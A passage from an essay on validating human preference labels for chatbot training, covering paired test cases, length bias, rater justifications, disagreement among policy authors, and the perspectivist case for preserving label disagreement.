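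Paired cases test whether raters respond to the feature that matters under the policy. In one version, a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix so they can avoid an accident. In the other, the user wants to make toxic gas on purpose. The chatbot gives the same answer to both. If the user's purpose is decisive under the policy, the two cases should get different labels. A rater who ignores the purpose will get exactly one of them right, which looks like guessing if the developer scores the cases separately. Scoring them as a pair reveals the difference, because someone who guesses gets both right a quarter of the time and a rater who ignores the purpose never does.

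The reverse test changes something that shouldn't matter, for example by padding the worse answer. If a rater's preference changes, length is influencing it. Both tests cover only features that somebody thought to vary, and it is hard to vary one at a time, since a reworded request may be longer and also sound more sinister. The developer should separate the two versions in a rater's queue so that the comparison isn't obvious.

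Another check needs no new labels. Harvey and colleagues recommend asking whether labels are too closely related to something they aren't supposed to measure. In the example, length alone predicts every label from the first group, which should make a developer suspicious. But the check can't show how strong the relationship should be. The policy favors the longer answer in 70% of pairs, and only labels from the people who wrote the policy could establish that.

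Finally, a developer can review raters' reasons. A rater who picks the longer answer for its length is right on 70 of the 100 pairs, but for the wrong reason, and the developer needs to know that reason to predict which labels will be wrong on other pairs. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes storing the guidelines with each label. Reviewers could then see whether raters often misapply a rule or cite different rules for the same kind of case.

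The reasons people give for their choices are not always the real ones. Many of Wu's participants justified choices they had never made. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, the task seems to have affected the "facts" that people gave as reasons. A rater who wants to pass review can also cite a plausible rule for any label. Reasons are most useful for finding cases that the policy's authors should personally review.

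### When the authors disagree

All of these tests assume that there is a policy intent to find, though one could object that hard cases have none. OpenAI's researchers often disagreed about summaries even when they had written the criteria themselves. Experts also disagreed in *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), where they sorted sentences about procurement into categories with a kappa of about 0.28. The paper attributes the low agreement to sentences with several defensible readings and doesn't use the experts' labels to decide which category is correct.

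The objection is stronger when a group writes the policy. He and colleagues note that vague wording helps lawmakers reach agreement, because each can vote for the meaning they prefer. If three people at a company approve a ban on "harmful medical advice" and each means something different by it, they have agreed on the wording without sharing an intent. It would then make little sense to measure how closely raters match the group's intent on cases where those meanings differ.

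Policy authors, unlike raters, can change the policy. They can discuss a disputed case, decide it, and write the decision down. OpenAI's researchers, for example, nearly always agreed on summaries they had discussed. In such cases the authors create an intent that didn't exist before, and raters can then follow it.

Courts and government agencies work in a similar way. He et al. describe how agencies turn vague laws into precise regulations, how courts follow earlier rulings, and how records of a law's drafting help later readers interpret it. They argue that developers who train models on written principles have few comparable safeguards. A developer could keep a file of decided cases with the reasons for each, and give it to raters along with the policy.

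When policy authors decide a case by discussion, the most senior person may simply get their way, and a different group might have reached a different decision. One way to test whether the decision depends on the group is to split the authors into two groups and have them discuss the same cases separately. If the groups disagree, the policy still doesn't settle those cases. The authors can then amend it, or accept either label and stop counting disagreement there as error. He et al. point out that leaving a rule open can be reasonable when nobody knows what cases will come up.

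The objection also applies only to some cases. Policy authors who can't agree about a neutral history of torture may easily agree that a chatbot shouldn't help someone poison a neighbor. Raters who label such help acceptable have made an error, even if the right label for the history is unsettled.

### The case for keeping disagreement

Perspectivism is the view, held by some researchers, that developers should often preserve disagreement instead of trying to eliminate it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) makes a related distinction between prescriptive labeling projects, where raters apply the one belief that the guidelines set out, and descriptive projects, where raters give their own views as they would in a survey. The paper recommends choosing one approach deliberately and documenting the choice.

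Perspectivism is most convincing when the question is how people react to something and the people most affected are a minority. Suppose 20% of users find a joke demeaning, mostly because it is about them. A majority vote of five randomly chosen raters will label it demeaning only about 6% of the time, and a vote of 25 raters less than 0.1% of the time. Adding raters, the usual remedy for noisy labels, therefore makes the minority's view less likely to appear in the data. Every rater may have answered honestly and carefully, in which case there is no error to correct. Storing the 80–20 split would preserve the minority's view.

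Perspectivists also question why policy intent should be the standard. Harvey and colleagues cite critics who argue that labeling can make one group's value judgments look like objective facts. Labels that follow a policy perfectly will reproduce any unfairness in it. Perspectivists have a practical argument too, because some of the research reviewed by Harvey and colleagues and by James found that models trained on the spread of labels for each item were more robust than models trained on a single label per item.

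Some disagreement comes from people who misread the question or clicked too quickly, not from differing points of view. Harvey and colleagues suggest that repeated items, the consistency check discussed earlier, can help distinguish such mistakes from real differences of opinion. Someone who finds the joke demeaning on both occasions probably holds that view, while someone whose answer changes may not have a settled one. A 2025 review that Harvey and colleagues cite found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported such a test.

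A chatbot also has to respond in some way when a user asks for the joke, and knowing that 20% of people object doesn't determine how. The policy writers have to decide how much weight to give that objection, and they can decide better if they know about it. Raters who apply the policy should then follow it, even if they are among the 20%. A separate survey should still record the raters' own views, so that the policy writers can consult them at the next revision.
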